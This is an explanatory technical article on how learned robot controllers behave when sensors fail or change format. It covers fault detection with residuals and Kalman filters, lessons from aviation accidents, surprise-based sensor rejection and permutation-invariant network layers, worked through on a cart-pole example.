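# Testing learned controllers when sensors fail or change format

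## Sensor faults, format changes and learned controllers

A controller takes in measurements such as positions, speeds or camera images many times a second and sends commands to a machine's motors. Engineers have long written equations by hand to turn these measurements into commands. In a learned controller, a training procedure finds the rule instead, usually in the form of a neural network. The procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by when computing each command, until the machine performs well.

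A learned controller is usually trained on readings from working sensors, in one order and one set of units. In use, a sensor may drift, freeze or stop detecting anything, and a technician may fit a replacement whose output has a different format. The controller will still output a well-formed command, and nothing in the command shows that the readings no longer mean what they did in training.

### How training produces a policy

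Researchers call the learned function a policy, and all the readings it receives at one time step an observation. Two kinds of training produce most policies. In one, reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, receives a score for the result (the reward), and shifts towards actions that score better. Engineers commonly do this in a simulator first because, as *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) explains, feedback from a real robot may be incomplete or late.

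In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert doing the task. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, raises the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025), a set of experiments on simulated robot arms with intermittent sensor readings, minimises the average of −log π(a* | b), where π is the policy, a* is the expert's action and b is a running summary of the observations so far. Both methods fit the policy to the observations seen in training, and neither trains it to act sensibly on others.

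### The observation model

The standard mathematical model for acting on imperfect sensor readings is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) defines it with eight components, three of which matter most for sensor problems. The world has a state s, which the policy never sees directly. Instead, the policy receives an observation o according to an observation model O(o | s), which gives the probability of each possible observation when the world is in state s. The policy then chooses an action a, and the state and action together determine how likely each next state is. For example, a satellite-navigation receiver may measure a robot's position but not its heading, so the heading is part of s but does not appear directly in o (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles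 of Robot Autonomy*).

Sensor faults and format changes both replace O with another model O′, but leave the laws of the world and the task unchanged. Kraske and colleagues treat decaying camera calibration and a damaged temperature sensor this way, and calculate how much O can change before a policy's expected score falls below a chosen threshold. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes faults that corrupt the record "without changing the underlying physical process".

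Some changes to O are reversible. If the channels arrive in a new order or in new units, the inverse operation restores the original readings exactly. A frozen sensor loses information that no later calculation on that channel can recover. Some faults are reversible, since subtracting a constant bias restores the original readings once its size is known, while a format change such as removing a channel may be impossible to undo. O′ can also depend on the past, because a frozen sensor keeps repeating the reading it had when it froze. Kraske and colleagues therefore analyse history-dependent deviations separately from fixed ones.

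In a new situation, unlike a sensor fault or format change, the sensors report correctly and in the usual format, but on a state that the designers or the training did not cover. The machine may be unable to distinguish this from a fault, and the Japanese company ispace has lost a lunar lander to each. In April 2023, its first lander flew over a crater rim about 3 km high and the measured altitude jumped. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software classified the jump as a sensor error and ignored the altitude sensor from then on. The lander came almost to rest about 5 km above the surface, sank slowly until its fuel ran out, and fell. The company's chief technology officer said in a briefing covered by SpaceNews that the software deliberately filtered out such readings to guard against failing hardware. In June 2025, the second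 lander's laser rangefinder delivered valid measurements too late for the craft to slow down, and ispace (2025) traced the cause to the rangefinder itself.

The two problems are also connected, because a wrong reading produces a wrong action, which takes the machine into a state that really is unfamiliar. Behaviour cloning has this weakness even with healthy sensors. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes how an early error leads to states the demonstrator rarely visited, where another error is more likely. Windmann and colleagues leave such feedback out of their scoring. That is reasonable for forecasting programs, whose outputs do not move anything, but it limits what a controller designer can learn from their results.

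### Kinds of fault and kinds of format change

Many well-documented cases come from aircraft and spacecraft with hand-written controllers, but sensors fail in the same ways whatever software reads them. Windmann and colleagues sort faults by whether they alter a reading's value, its timing or its availability.

Bias, drift and noise are three of the four faults that alter the value a sensor reports. A bias adds a constant. For example, a radar that points slightly off its intended axis shifts the bearing of every object by the same angle. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) discusses this misalignment as a calibration fault. Drift is an error that grows slowly, as when temperature gradually upsets the calibration of a car's lidar (a scanning laser rangefinder). Calibration errors are probably the key source of both bias and drift, according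 to *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019). Noise is random scatter, and it increases when a lidar's light detector ages and starts to register points that are not there.

A spike is a brief, large departure from the true value. On 7 October 2008, one of the three air-data units on Qantas flight 72 began sending spikes in angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight computers then pitched the aircraft nose-down. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's accident investigators, the ATSB, describes the event.

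Delays and other timing errors can do harm even when every sensor value is correct. On the sixth flight of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, in May 2021, a glitch lost one camera image and gave all later images inaccurate timestamps. The timestamps mattered far more than the lost image, because they made the navigation program compare each picture with what the camera should have seen at a different moment, and so it kept correcting errors that did not exist. The helicopter swung by more than 20 degrees in roll and pitch but landed safely within about 5 metres of its target, according to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*.

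Stuck values and losses affect the availability of sensor data. A dead pixel shows the same dark or bright dot whatever the camera points at. Failing timing electronics make a lidar drop whole frames. *Tureis* (2026), a study of smart-home sensors, calls a complete shutdown a fail-stop fault. Software can detect a shutdown from the missing data, but a stuck or drifting sensor is harder to detect because it keeps delivering plausible numbers. Any of these faults may be permanent, like a cracked lens, or intermittent, like a loose cable.

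Possenti and colleagues count fog as an environmental fault because it corrupts the image, but it doesn't break anything in the camera and would not count as a fault under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard.

In a format change the readings are correct and only their delivery differs from training. The main cases are these:

- Channels arrive in another order. Ha and Tang (2021), in *Permutation-Invariant Neural Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, reshuffled the 28 readings of a simulated walking robot every 200 time steps.
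- Channels appear or disappear. Ha and Tang also gave a controller 15 signals in place of its usual five, with pure noise on the other ten. In the opposite direction, a cheaper version of a robot may ship without one of its force sensors.
- Units change, as when a replacement gyroscope reports degrees per second instead of radians per second.
- Resolution changes. A policy that trained on images of 96 by 96 pixels receives four times as many numbers from a camera of 192 by 192.
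- A camera or other sensor moves. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026), a policy that had trained with sensors at one set of points in a simulated fluid typically did poorly with the sensors elsewhere, though the fluid obeyed the same equations.

The two groups overlap. A camera can deliver the same picture whether an engineer moved it on purpose or vibration shook it out of place, and Possenti and colleagues class the second case as a calibration fault. The ATSB concluded that the faulty unit on Qantas 72 had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. The value was correct but in the wrong channel, which is a reordering, and the flight computers received it as a spike.

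### Five readings from a pole on a cart

A standard test problem is small enough to show what goes wrong inside the network. A cart runs on a track with a pole hinged to its top, and the policy pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (Tang and Ha, 2021) uses a version in which the policy receives five readings: the cart's position and velocity, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle from upright, and the pole's angular velocity. The cosine and sine replace the angle itself because they avoid discontinuities, as *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (2025) explains. An angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 as the pole comes full circle.

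Suppose the readings at one instant are 0.2 m, −0.1 m/s, 0.98, 0.2 and 0.5 rad/s, where positive means right. The cart is a little right of centre and rolling slowly left. The pole leans right by about 11.5 degrees and is falling further, so the cart should move right to get back under it.

The simplest policy that does this is a weighted sum, in effect a network with one unit. Weights of 1, 2, 0, 30 and 10 are enough to balance a light one-metre pole on a one-kilogram cart. The force in newtons is then

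1 × 0.2 + 2 × (−0.1) + 0 × 0.98 + 30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5 = 11,

a push to the right. The weight of 30 belongs to the fourth position in the list. Nothing in the arithmetic refers to a sine, and whatever number arrives fourth gets multiplied by 30.

| Change | Readings the policy receives | Force it computes | Correct force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, −0.1, 0.98, 0.2, 0.5 | 11 N | 11 N |
| Cosine and sine swap places | 0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.98, 0.5 | 34.4 N | 11 N |
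| Position gains a bias of 0.3 m | 0.5, −0.1, 0.98, 0.2, 0.5 | 11.3 N | 11 N |
| Angular velocity freezes at 0.5; cart and pole later reach rest, centred and upright | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5 | 5 N | 0 N |
| Sine is lost and zero takes its place | 0.2, −0.1, 0.98, 0, 0.5 | 5 N | 11 N |
| Angular velocity arrives in degrees per second | 0.2, −0.1, 0.98, 0.2, 28.6 | 292 N | 11 N |

After the swap, the fourth entry holds the sine of about 78 degrees, as if the pole lay nearly flat, and the policy pushes three times too hard. The third entry holds the cosine of the same angle, so even a check that the two squares add up to one would pass. Swapping position and sine would change nothing at this instant, since both are 0.2, and would do harm only once the two values differed.

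The bias barely alters the force, but it persists, so the policy settles where the position reading is zero, 0.3 m left of the true centre. An offset in the sine is much worse. With an error of 0.1, equivalent to less than six degrees of lean, the forces balance only when the cart is 3 m left of centre, past the end of many tracks.

Freezing does no harm at the moment it happens, because the frozen value is still right. As the pole moves, though, the policy keeps adding 5 N to the right whatever the pole is doing, and it has lost the term that damped the pole's swing. With these weights, it can no longer keep the pole up.

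When a reading is lost, the software has to put a number in its place. Noronha and Liang use zero, writing the result as õ = m·o + (1 − m)·0, where m is 1 if the observation arrives and 0 if it does not. But zero can also be a real reading, since a sine of zero describes an upright pole. If all five readings are lost at once, the policy receives zero for both the cosine and the sine, which is impossible for any angle.

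Changing the units from radians to degrees multiplies the angular velocity by about 57 but does not affect the sine and cosine, which have no units. A real motor would hit its limit and push the cart with full force.

Larger networks repeat this arrangement. The ordinary network that Tang and Ha used for comparison has 16 units in its first layer, so each input position has its own 16 weights, and the rest of the network depends on the resulting sums. Its average score fell from 593 to 38 when they shuffled its inputs. A sixth reading would have no weights, so the program would stop with a visible error. Every change in the table still gives the network five numbers, so none of them raises an error.

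All of the damage from the swap and the new units comes from the fixed weights. With the bias, the frozen value and the lost reading, the number is wrong, so any policy that relied on it would perform worse. Fixed weights also mean that a faulty channel keeps exactly the influence it had when it worked.

### Reliability and safety

The engineering society IEEE distinguishes reliability, which is whether a system performs its function, from safety, which is whether it causes harm. It adds that a highly reliable system can still be unsafe. For example, the cart could reliably keep the pole up and still hit somebody standing near the track.

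Reliability and safety can differ in the examples above. With the position bias, the pole stays up as well as before, but the cart works 0.3 m closer to anyone on its left, so the machine is reliable but less safe. If a lost reading triggers a switch that cuts the motor, the pole falls but nobody gets hurt.

Qantas Flight 72 shows the same gap in an airliner. The air-data unit met the manufacturer's reliability specification, and the ATSB knew of only three occurrences of its failure mode in over 128 million hours of operation. Yet at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety" (quoted in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*).

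The difference affects how quickly something has to intervene. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) separates erratic behaviour, which a monitor should catch fast, from stalling, which can wait. That holds for an arm at a workbench, but a drone in the air cannot simply stop, and for such machines failing the task often also means doing harm. The difference also affects what a test result means, because a single task score like Tang and Ha's measures only reliability. Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses in its sensor-failure experiments, tracks collisions and other violations as well as task success.

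### Five approaches

Engineers have proposed five main ways to keep a learned controller safe when its sensor readings are faulty or change format. Fault detection compares each reading with a value predicted from a model or from other sensors, uses the difference (the residual) to find the faulty sensor, and compensates for the fault. A permutation-invariant network computes the same action whatever order its inputs arrive in. Canonicalization converts readings from any sensor layout into one fixed format before the controller receives them. Training on failures removes or corrupts sensors during training so that the controller learns to act without them. A runtime monitor checks the learned controller's behaviour and inputs, and switches to a simpler backup controller when either looks untrustworthy.

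## The case for detecting a faulty sensor and working around it

Fault detection repairs the sensor readings before the policy receives them, so the policy keeps getting the kind of observations it was trained on. Engineers can add the detection program to an existing policy without retraining it. The program's alarms also identify the part that a mechanic needs to replace.

The best argument for the method is its record in aviation. The Airbus A330 and A340 flew over 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009 with software that compared angle-of-attack readings from three air-data units. The ATSB knows of only one flight in that time, Qantas 72, on which bad angle-of-attack data from one unit got past the software and caused the aircraft to pitch down.

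### Duplicate sensors and voting

The simplest check compares two sensors that measure the same quantity. If their readings differ by more than the normal error, at least one is wrong, but the comparison cannot show which. With three sensors, the software can use the median, or middle value. If the readings are 2.3, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees, the average is 18.4 but the median is still 2.3.

The A330's flight computers use the median for most air-data quantities. They also stop using a unit for the rest of the flight if one of its values stays too far from the median for too long. For angle of attack the limit is one second, and the computers compare the values 25 times a second, so about 25 readings in a row have to be wrong. This delay keeps the computers from rejecting a working unit because of a brief glitch.

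Voting works only if the sensors fail independently. The A330 has one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can give similar wrong readings. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, the software rejected the correct left-hand sensor for this reason. Airbus then rewrote the voting rule, and the new rule contained the flaw that later caused the Qantas accident.

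### Checking sensors against a model

Three copies of every sensor are expensive and heavy. Physical laws relate the different quantities that sensors measure, so engineers can use the other sensors to calculate what one should read, then take the difference between that value and its actual reading as the residual.

The pole on the cart offers an easy example, because the policy receives both the cosine and the sine of one angle, and cos² + sin² − 1 is always zero. Suppose the sine channel froze at 0.7 when the pole leaned by about 44 degrees, and the pole has since come back to 11.5 degrees. The cosine is 0.98 and the sine should be 0.2. The residual is

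0.98² + 0.7² − 1 = 0.45,

which is far too large to be noise. Without a check, the policy would push with 26 N instead of 11 N. But the residual does not show which of the two channels is wrong, and it stays at zero if the channels swap places.

The pole's motion provides another relation. The sine changes at a rate equal to the cosine times the angular velocity ω:

d(sin)/dt = cos × ω.

After a swap, the channel labelled "sine" holds the cosine, which falls by 0.1 per second as the pole leans further. The channel labelled "cosine" holds 0.2, so the relation predicts that the "sine" channel will rise by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per second. The residual is −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2, so a check built for broken sensors can also reveal a format change.

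This relation works only while the pole is moving. If the channels swap while the pole stands upright and still, ω is zero and so is the residual. The policy then receives a sine of 1 and pushes with 30 N, and the residual grows only once the pole starts to fall.

Some faults don't violate any relation between the readings. The physics is the same everywhere along the track, so a constant bias of 0.3 m in the cart's position is consistent with all the other readings. Detecting the bias requires a second position sensor or a marker at a known point on the track.

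### Finding the faulty channel

To isolate a fault, engineers construct several residuals that each leave out one sensor. A fault in a sensor cannot affect the residual that leaves it out. For the pole, combining the relations above gives three such residuals:

- without angular velocity: cos² + sin² − 1
- without the cosine: (d(sin)/dt)² − (1 − sin²) × ω²
- without the sine: (d(cos)/dt)² − (1 − cos²) × ω²

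The table gives their values when the pole leans by 11.5 degrees and turns at 0.5 radians per second.

| Problem | Without angular velocity | Without the cosine | Without the sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine frozen at 0.7 | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Cosine frozen at 0.7 | −0.47 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Angular velocity in degrees per second | 0 | −788 | −33 |
| Sine and cosine swapped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each single-channel problem leaves a zero in a different column. The swap leaves zeros in every column because squaring removes the signs, so the software still needs the original relation for d(sin)/dt to detect it. Even then, a gyroscope mounted upside down produces the same pattern as a swap. Two simultaneous faults can make all three residuals non-zero, in which case the software can detect a problem but not locate it.

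### Thresholds and false alarms

Sensor noise keeps residuals from being exactly zero, so the software needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A common choice is three standard deviations, which normally distributed noise exceeds 0.27% of the time. At 50 readings a second, or 180,000 an hour, each channel would produce about 486 false alarms an hour. Five channels together would produce one roughly every second and a half. If each alarm removed a healthy sensor, the machine would work better without the detector.

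A five-sigma threshold reduces this to about one false alarm per channel in ten hours, but it also misses smaller faults. Suppose each sine reading has a random error of 0.001. The rate of change calculated from two readings 0.02 seconds apart then has an error of about 0.07. Even a three-sigma threshold would be 0.21, just above the residual of 0.2 that a swap produces.

A Kalman filter reduces the noise by combining all the sensors over time. It keeps an estimate ŝ of the machine's state and a matrix P that describes the estimate's uncertainty. Before each observation o arrives, the filter predicts the new state from the last estimate and the last action a:

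ŝ⁻ = Fŝ + Ga and P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q.

It then calculates the innovation r, the difference between the observation and its predicted value, and the innovation's expected spread S:

r = o − Hŝ⁻ and S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R.

F and G describe how the machine moves, H converts a state into sensor readings, and Q and R are the variances of outside disturbances and sensor noise. The innovation test raises an alarm when

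rᵀS⁻¹r > c.

With one sensor, this is the squared innovation divided by its variance, so c = 9 is a three-sigma test. With five sensors, c = 18.2 gives the same 0.27% false-alarm rate if the model is right and the noise is normal. The pole's equations are nonlinear, so engineers approximate them with linear ones near the current state.

After the test, the filter corrects its estimate by a fraction of the innovation, which makes slow faults hard to detect. Suppose the filter predicts the cart's position to within 1 cm and the sensor's noise is 3 cm, so a normal innovation is about 3.2 cm. A sudden bias of 30 cm is more than nine times that and sets off the alarm. If the reading instead drifts by 1 cm per second and the filter adds a tenth of each innovation to its estimate, the estimate follows the drift, which adds only about 2 mm to the innovation. After 30 seconds the error has also reached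 30 cm, but without setting off the alarm.

A cumulative-sum detector, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations that would each pass a threshold. If z is the innovation divided by its standard deviation, the detector calculates at each step k

gₖ = max(0, gₖ₋₁ + zₖ − κ)

and raises an alarm when g exceeds a limit h. The allowance κ (kappa) makes g fall back towards zero when the sensor is healthy. A second sum with −z covers errors in the other direction.

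With κ = 0.5 and h = 5, the detector finds a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings on average, whereas a three-sigma test needs about 44. It also raises slightly fewer false alarms, about 390 an hour. Doubling h to 10 cuts false alarms to two or three an hour and increases the delay only to about 20 readings, or 0.4 seconds. The detector still misses the slow drift in position, because the drift's innovation is only 0.06 standard deviations, less than the κ subtracted at every step. All these rates assume that successive errors are independent, which would not hold if the model of the machine were flawed.

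### Reconfiguration

Once the software has found the faulty sensor, it can switch to a duplicate, calculate the missing value from other sensors, or change to a controller that does not need that sensor. In the frozen-sine example, the cosine gives the size of the true sine, √(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.2, but not its sign. With the wrong sign, the policy would push with −1 N instead of 11 N. The software can determine the sign by starting from the last trustworthy sine and adding cos × ω × 0.02 at each step. The policy then receives 0.2 again and needs no retraining.

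After the repair, the software calculates the sine from the cosine and the angular velocity, so it can no longer use the sine to check either of them. If the cosine reading freezes next, the residual cos² + sin² − 1 may stay near zero, and this check would then miss the fault.

Another option is to estimate the size of the fault and compensate for it. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026) does this for a simulated four-rotor drone whose controller was trained with reinforcement learning. An observer, a program that runs a model of the drone alongside the drone itself, estimates the drone's state and the faults in its sensors and motors. Wafi proves that the estimation error shrinks exponentially to zero when faults are constant and there are no disturbances, but only that it stays within bounds when faults change slowly and disturbances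 are limited. Both results assume a linear model of a drone near hover, so they do not cover sudden faults during violent manoeuvres.

### Three accidents

Qantas 72 shows how an unforeseen fault can defeat a good voting rule. After the 1991 test flight, Airbus replaced the median for angle of attack with the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either sensor moved too far from the median of all three, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next readings without comparing them. This rule coped with a sudden jump, a steady runaway and a single spike. On the Qantas flight, however, one spike started the 1.2-second hold and another was present when it ended. The computers averaged the false 50.6 degrees with the correct 2.3 to get about 26, and commanded the elevators to push the nose down. A plain median would have ignored both spikes. The computers did not reject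 the faulty unit because neither spike lasted the full second required.

Before the aircraft entered service, safety engineers examined the rule by listing the ways each component could fail and tracing the effects. The list of failures that the air-data unit's manufacturer supplied did not include repeated spikes. Airbus found only one way for bad data to cause such a dive, which was for two units to fail together, and estimated its probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. The ATSB notes that checking angle of attack against the aircraft's pitch might have prevented the accident. Such a check would have been a residual like the ones for the pole, but nobody had identified a need for it in 1992.

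Air France flight 447, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 after its three Pitot probes failed together. These forward-facing tubes measure airspeed from air pressure. Ice crystals probably blocked them, according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency. Such icing usually lasts only a minute or two, but during that time it can make an airspeed of 272 knots read as 97.

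The A330's computers take the median of the three airspeeds. If one deviates from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two, and if those two disagree, they reject both. If two probes ice up in the same way, the computers therefore reject the working one. Airbus had partly allowed for this by making the computers also react when the resulting speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, even if the probes agree.

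The fault detection on flight 447 worked. The Flight Safety Foundation writes that the system rejected the air data and reverted to a simpler control mode "as designed". But with no trustworthy airspeed left, reconfiguring meant switching off the autopilot and automatic stall protection and leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. They did not recognise the problem and stalled it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the airspeeds went wrong, killing all 228 people on board. Another validity rule could make such a stall harder to recognise. The computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speeds are below 60 knots, so the stall warning stops if a stall brings them that low.

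Even a few failures with a shared cause can greatly raise the chance of losing several sensors at once. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three, the chance of losing them all is 1 in a million, over thirty times higher. A fourth sensor of the same type would hardly change that figure.

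The Boeing 737 MAX carries two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down at high angles of attack, relied on only one at a time. In October 2018 a mechanic replaced the left vane on a Lion Air aircraft, and the new one read 21 degrees wrong, as Keneally (2019) reports in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*. The aircraft crashed the next day, killing all 189 people on board, and a second MAX crashed in 2019 after another vane malfunctioned. Comparing the Lion Air aircraft's two vanes would have exposed the 21-degree error.

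Boeing's safety analysis had also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. As on flight 447, the last step in handling the fault depended on a person understanding the failure in time.

Boeing's fix is a strong argument for residuals. With only two vanes, the software cannot take a majority vote, so engineers wrote five monitors that compare each vane's behaviour with what is expected. For example, a vane should swing briefly to a high value as the aircraft lifts off, then settle near zero once the aircraft gains speed. After a bird strike, a vane may jump to a very high value and lose the heating current that keeps it free of ice. When a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the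 pilots see which vane has failed.

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) reports that the company's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure in them. This is good evidence about the kinds of failure that have already happened, but weaker evidence about fault coverage (the probability that a fault, once it occurs, is handled safely) for new kinds. Before 2008, a similar search of A330 records might well have found no problem with the Airbus rule.

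US regulators now require the upgrade or an equivalent. The FAA certified the first 737-10, the largest MAX, in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). New MAX aircraft must have the system from one year after that approval, and those already flying must have it within three years (Federal Register, 2025).

### Surprise as a learned residual

Engineers can write equations for a pole or a vane, but not for every pixel of a street scene. A trained network can make the predictions instead. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* uses DreamerV3, a world model, which is a network that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. At each time step, the network first predicts a compact description z of the situation from its history h, in the form of probabilities p(z | h). It then takes in the new observation x and updates them to q(z | h, x). The surprise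 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln[q(z) / p(z)].

Suppose the model predicts a clear road with 90% probability and an obstacle with 10%. If a new image leaves these probabilities unchanged, the surprise is zero. If noise in the image changes both to 50%, the surprise is 0.51. As with a Kalman innovation, a larger value means a worse match with the prediction.

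The method first measures the surprise that each sensor causes on its own, with the other inputs set to zero. It then removes the most surprising sensor, then the two most surprising, and so on, remeasuring the surprise each time. The policy acts on whichever set of inputs gave the lowest surprise. For seven sensors this takes 14 calculations, whereas trying every combination would take 128. The researchers also hid random sensors during training, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself cause surprise.

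The researchers tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, on a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. The driving agent had seven inputs, and they corrupted up to five of them with noise, glare, flickering contrast or delay, without telling the agent. They compared it with an ordinary agent, one trained on noisy images, and one trained with hidden sensors but unable to choose which to ignore. The surprise-based agent generally scored highest as failures accumulated, while the ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below. Its lead over the agent trained with hidden sensors is the most informative result, because it suggests that choosing which sensors to ignore helps beyond the training itself. Delay hurt every agent, probably because an old image still looks like a real one.

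In Safety Gymnasium, the agents had three overlapping camera views, and the surprise-based agent again earned the highest scores under most kinds of corruption. The researchers measured the ratio of task score to safety violations. They report that the method improved this ratio on all the tasks, though elsewhere they call the method competitive with the others.

A version for agents with a single camera rejects an image when it looks too abnormal and acts on the world model's prediction instead. In one experiment, the researchers compared two ways of deciding what to reject, one using surprise and the other using an image classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without Gaussian noise (random variation in each pixel). The table gives average driving scores on the four-lane road with three quarters of the images corrupted.

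| Corruption | Surprise | Classifier trained on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 242 | 572 |
| Blocked view | 276 | 484 |
| Colour fringes | 106 | −188 |
| Flickering contrast | 72 | −466 |
| Glare | 100 | −578 |

The classifier did better on the fault it had trained on and on blocked views, but much worse on the other three. Scores varied between runs by 130 to 630 points either way, so the smaller gaps mean little. The large gaps for glare and flickering contrast still support the main reason for using a predictive model, which is that nobody has to list the faults in advance.

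However, surprise can be high either because a sensor is broken or because something unexpected has happened. In the road example, a working camera that sees a real obstacle might raise the probability of an obstacle from 10% to 90%. The surprise is then 1.76, over three times the value for the noisy image, so the method would favour a sensor that missed the obstacle. The software on ispace's first lunar lander made this mistake with a much simpler rule when it rejected a correct altitude reading over a crater rim.

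The multi-sensor experiments also always left at least one sensor unaffected. The researchers used different kinds of input because they expected identical duplicates to fail together. But four of the seven inputs in CARLA were bird's-eye views that the simulator rendered from its own data about the road. A real car would have to compute such views from its cameras and lidar, so one dirty lens could spoil several of them at once. If every input is wrong, as the airspeeds were on flight 447, the method can only pick the least surprising of the wrong inputs.

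## The case for policies that ignore the order of their inputs

The residuals for the pole could fail to reveal a swap of the sine and cosine channels or make it look like another fault. A permutation-invariant policy doesn't need to detect the swap because it ignores the order of its channels. A crossed cable or a software update that reorders the readings therefore does no lasting harm to its performance.

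The main argument for this approach is that invariance to input order comes from the structure of the network, so engineers can prove it for every possible order before training starts. The approach also needs no threshold and produces no false alarms. Many networks of this kind also accept more or fewer channels than they had in training.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be an observation, s a reordering of its channels, and x[s] the same readings in the new order. A function f is permutation-invariant if

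f(x[s]) = f(x)

for every x and every s. Take the cosine, sine and angular velocity of the leaning pole: 0.98, 0.2 and 0.5. Their average is 0.56 in any order, so the average is invariant. The policy with fixed weights is not, since swapping the first two readings changed its push from 11 N to 34.4 N.

A function h is permutation-equivariant if its outputs change places in the same way as its inputs:

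h(x[s]) = h(x)[s].

Squaring each reading is an example of an equivariant function. Equivariant functions have one output for every input, so they cannot directly produce a fixed number of motor commands. They are still useful inside a network, because an equivariant step followed by a sum or an average is invariant.

A policy that always outputs zero is invariant to the order of its inputs, but the difficulty is to achieve invariance in a policy that also controls the machine well. Shuffling the channels during training might teach a network to cope with different orders. This is manageable for five channels, which have 120 possible orders, but the 28 readings of a simulated walking robot have about 3 × 10²⁹. *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents* (Pedersen and Risi, 2022) adds that a network cannot interpolate between orders, because there is nothing halfway between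 two of them. By contrast, an image classifier trained on pictures rotated by 10 and 20 degrees can probably handle 15.

Pedersen and Risi give two conditions that a network must meet. No trained weight may be tied to a particular position in the list of inputs. To accept any number of inputs, the network must also combine them into a fixed-size summary.

### The AttentionNeuron layer

Tang and Ha meet both conditions with a layer called AttentionNeuron, which they put in front of an otherwise ordinary policy. For the pole on the cart, the layer works as follows:

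1. Each reading goes into its own copy of one small network that has a memory. The copies share the same weights but keep separate memories, and each also receives the policy's previous action. The copy outputs a key, a short list of numbers that characterises the signal on that channel.
2. Each channel also supplies a value, which in this task is simply the reading.
3. The layer has 16 queries. These are lists of numbers that depend on the trained weights but not on the observation.
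4. The layer multiplies each query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The function tanh then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, which gives the weight of that channel for that query.
5. For each query, the layer multiplies every value by its weight and adds up the results. The 16 sums form a summary m, and an ordinary set of weights converts m into a force.

In matrix form, the summary at time t is

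m_t = σ( [QW_q][K(o_t, a_{t−1})W_k]ᵀ / √d_q ) [V(o_t)W_v].

Row i of K is the key f_k(o_t[i], a_{t−1}), and row i of V is the value f_v(o_t[i]), where o_t[i] is the reading on channel i and a_{t−1} is the previous action. The 16 rows of Q are fixed queries. The matrices W_q, W_k and W_v transform the queries, keys and values. W_q and W_k are learned, while W_v leaves the values unchanged in this task. Each transformed query has length d_q, and σ is tanh.

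The proof of invariance takes only a few lines. Write q_j for query j after adjustment, and k_i and v_i for the key and value of channel i. Entry j of the summary is then

m_j = Σᵢ tanh(q_j · k_i / √d_q) × v_i.

Each term depends on one channel and on a query shared by all channels. Reordering the channels only reorders the terms, which does not change their sum. Every m_j therefore stays the same, and so does the force.

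For images, Tang and Ha replace tanh with softmax, which divides the exponential of each match by the sum of the exponentials over all channels, so that the attention weights add up to one. The order of the channels doesn't affect that sum, so the proof still holds for any network parameters, including random ones before training.

The proof covers only orderings that stay fixed for the whole run, because a key depends on what its copy of the network has received so far. If two cables change places halfway through, each copy still has the memory of its old channel, and the output can change until that memory reflects the new one.

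### A three-channel example

A stripped-down version of the layer can reproduce the 11 N push. The position and velocity terms cancelled out in that calculation, so the other three channels are enough.

Suppose there is one query, equal to 1, and each key is a single number. The shared network has identified the three signals and assigned them these keys:

| Channel | Value | Key | Weight, tanh(key) | Weight × value |
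|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sine | 0.2 | 0.973 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Angular velocity | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The summary is 0 + 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.275. If the final layer multiplies this by 40, the force is 11 N. Now let the sine arrive first and the cosine second. Their keys move with them, and the sum becomes

0.75 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.275,

which gives 11 N again.

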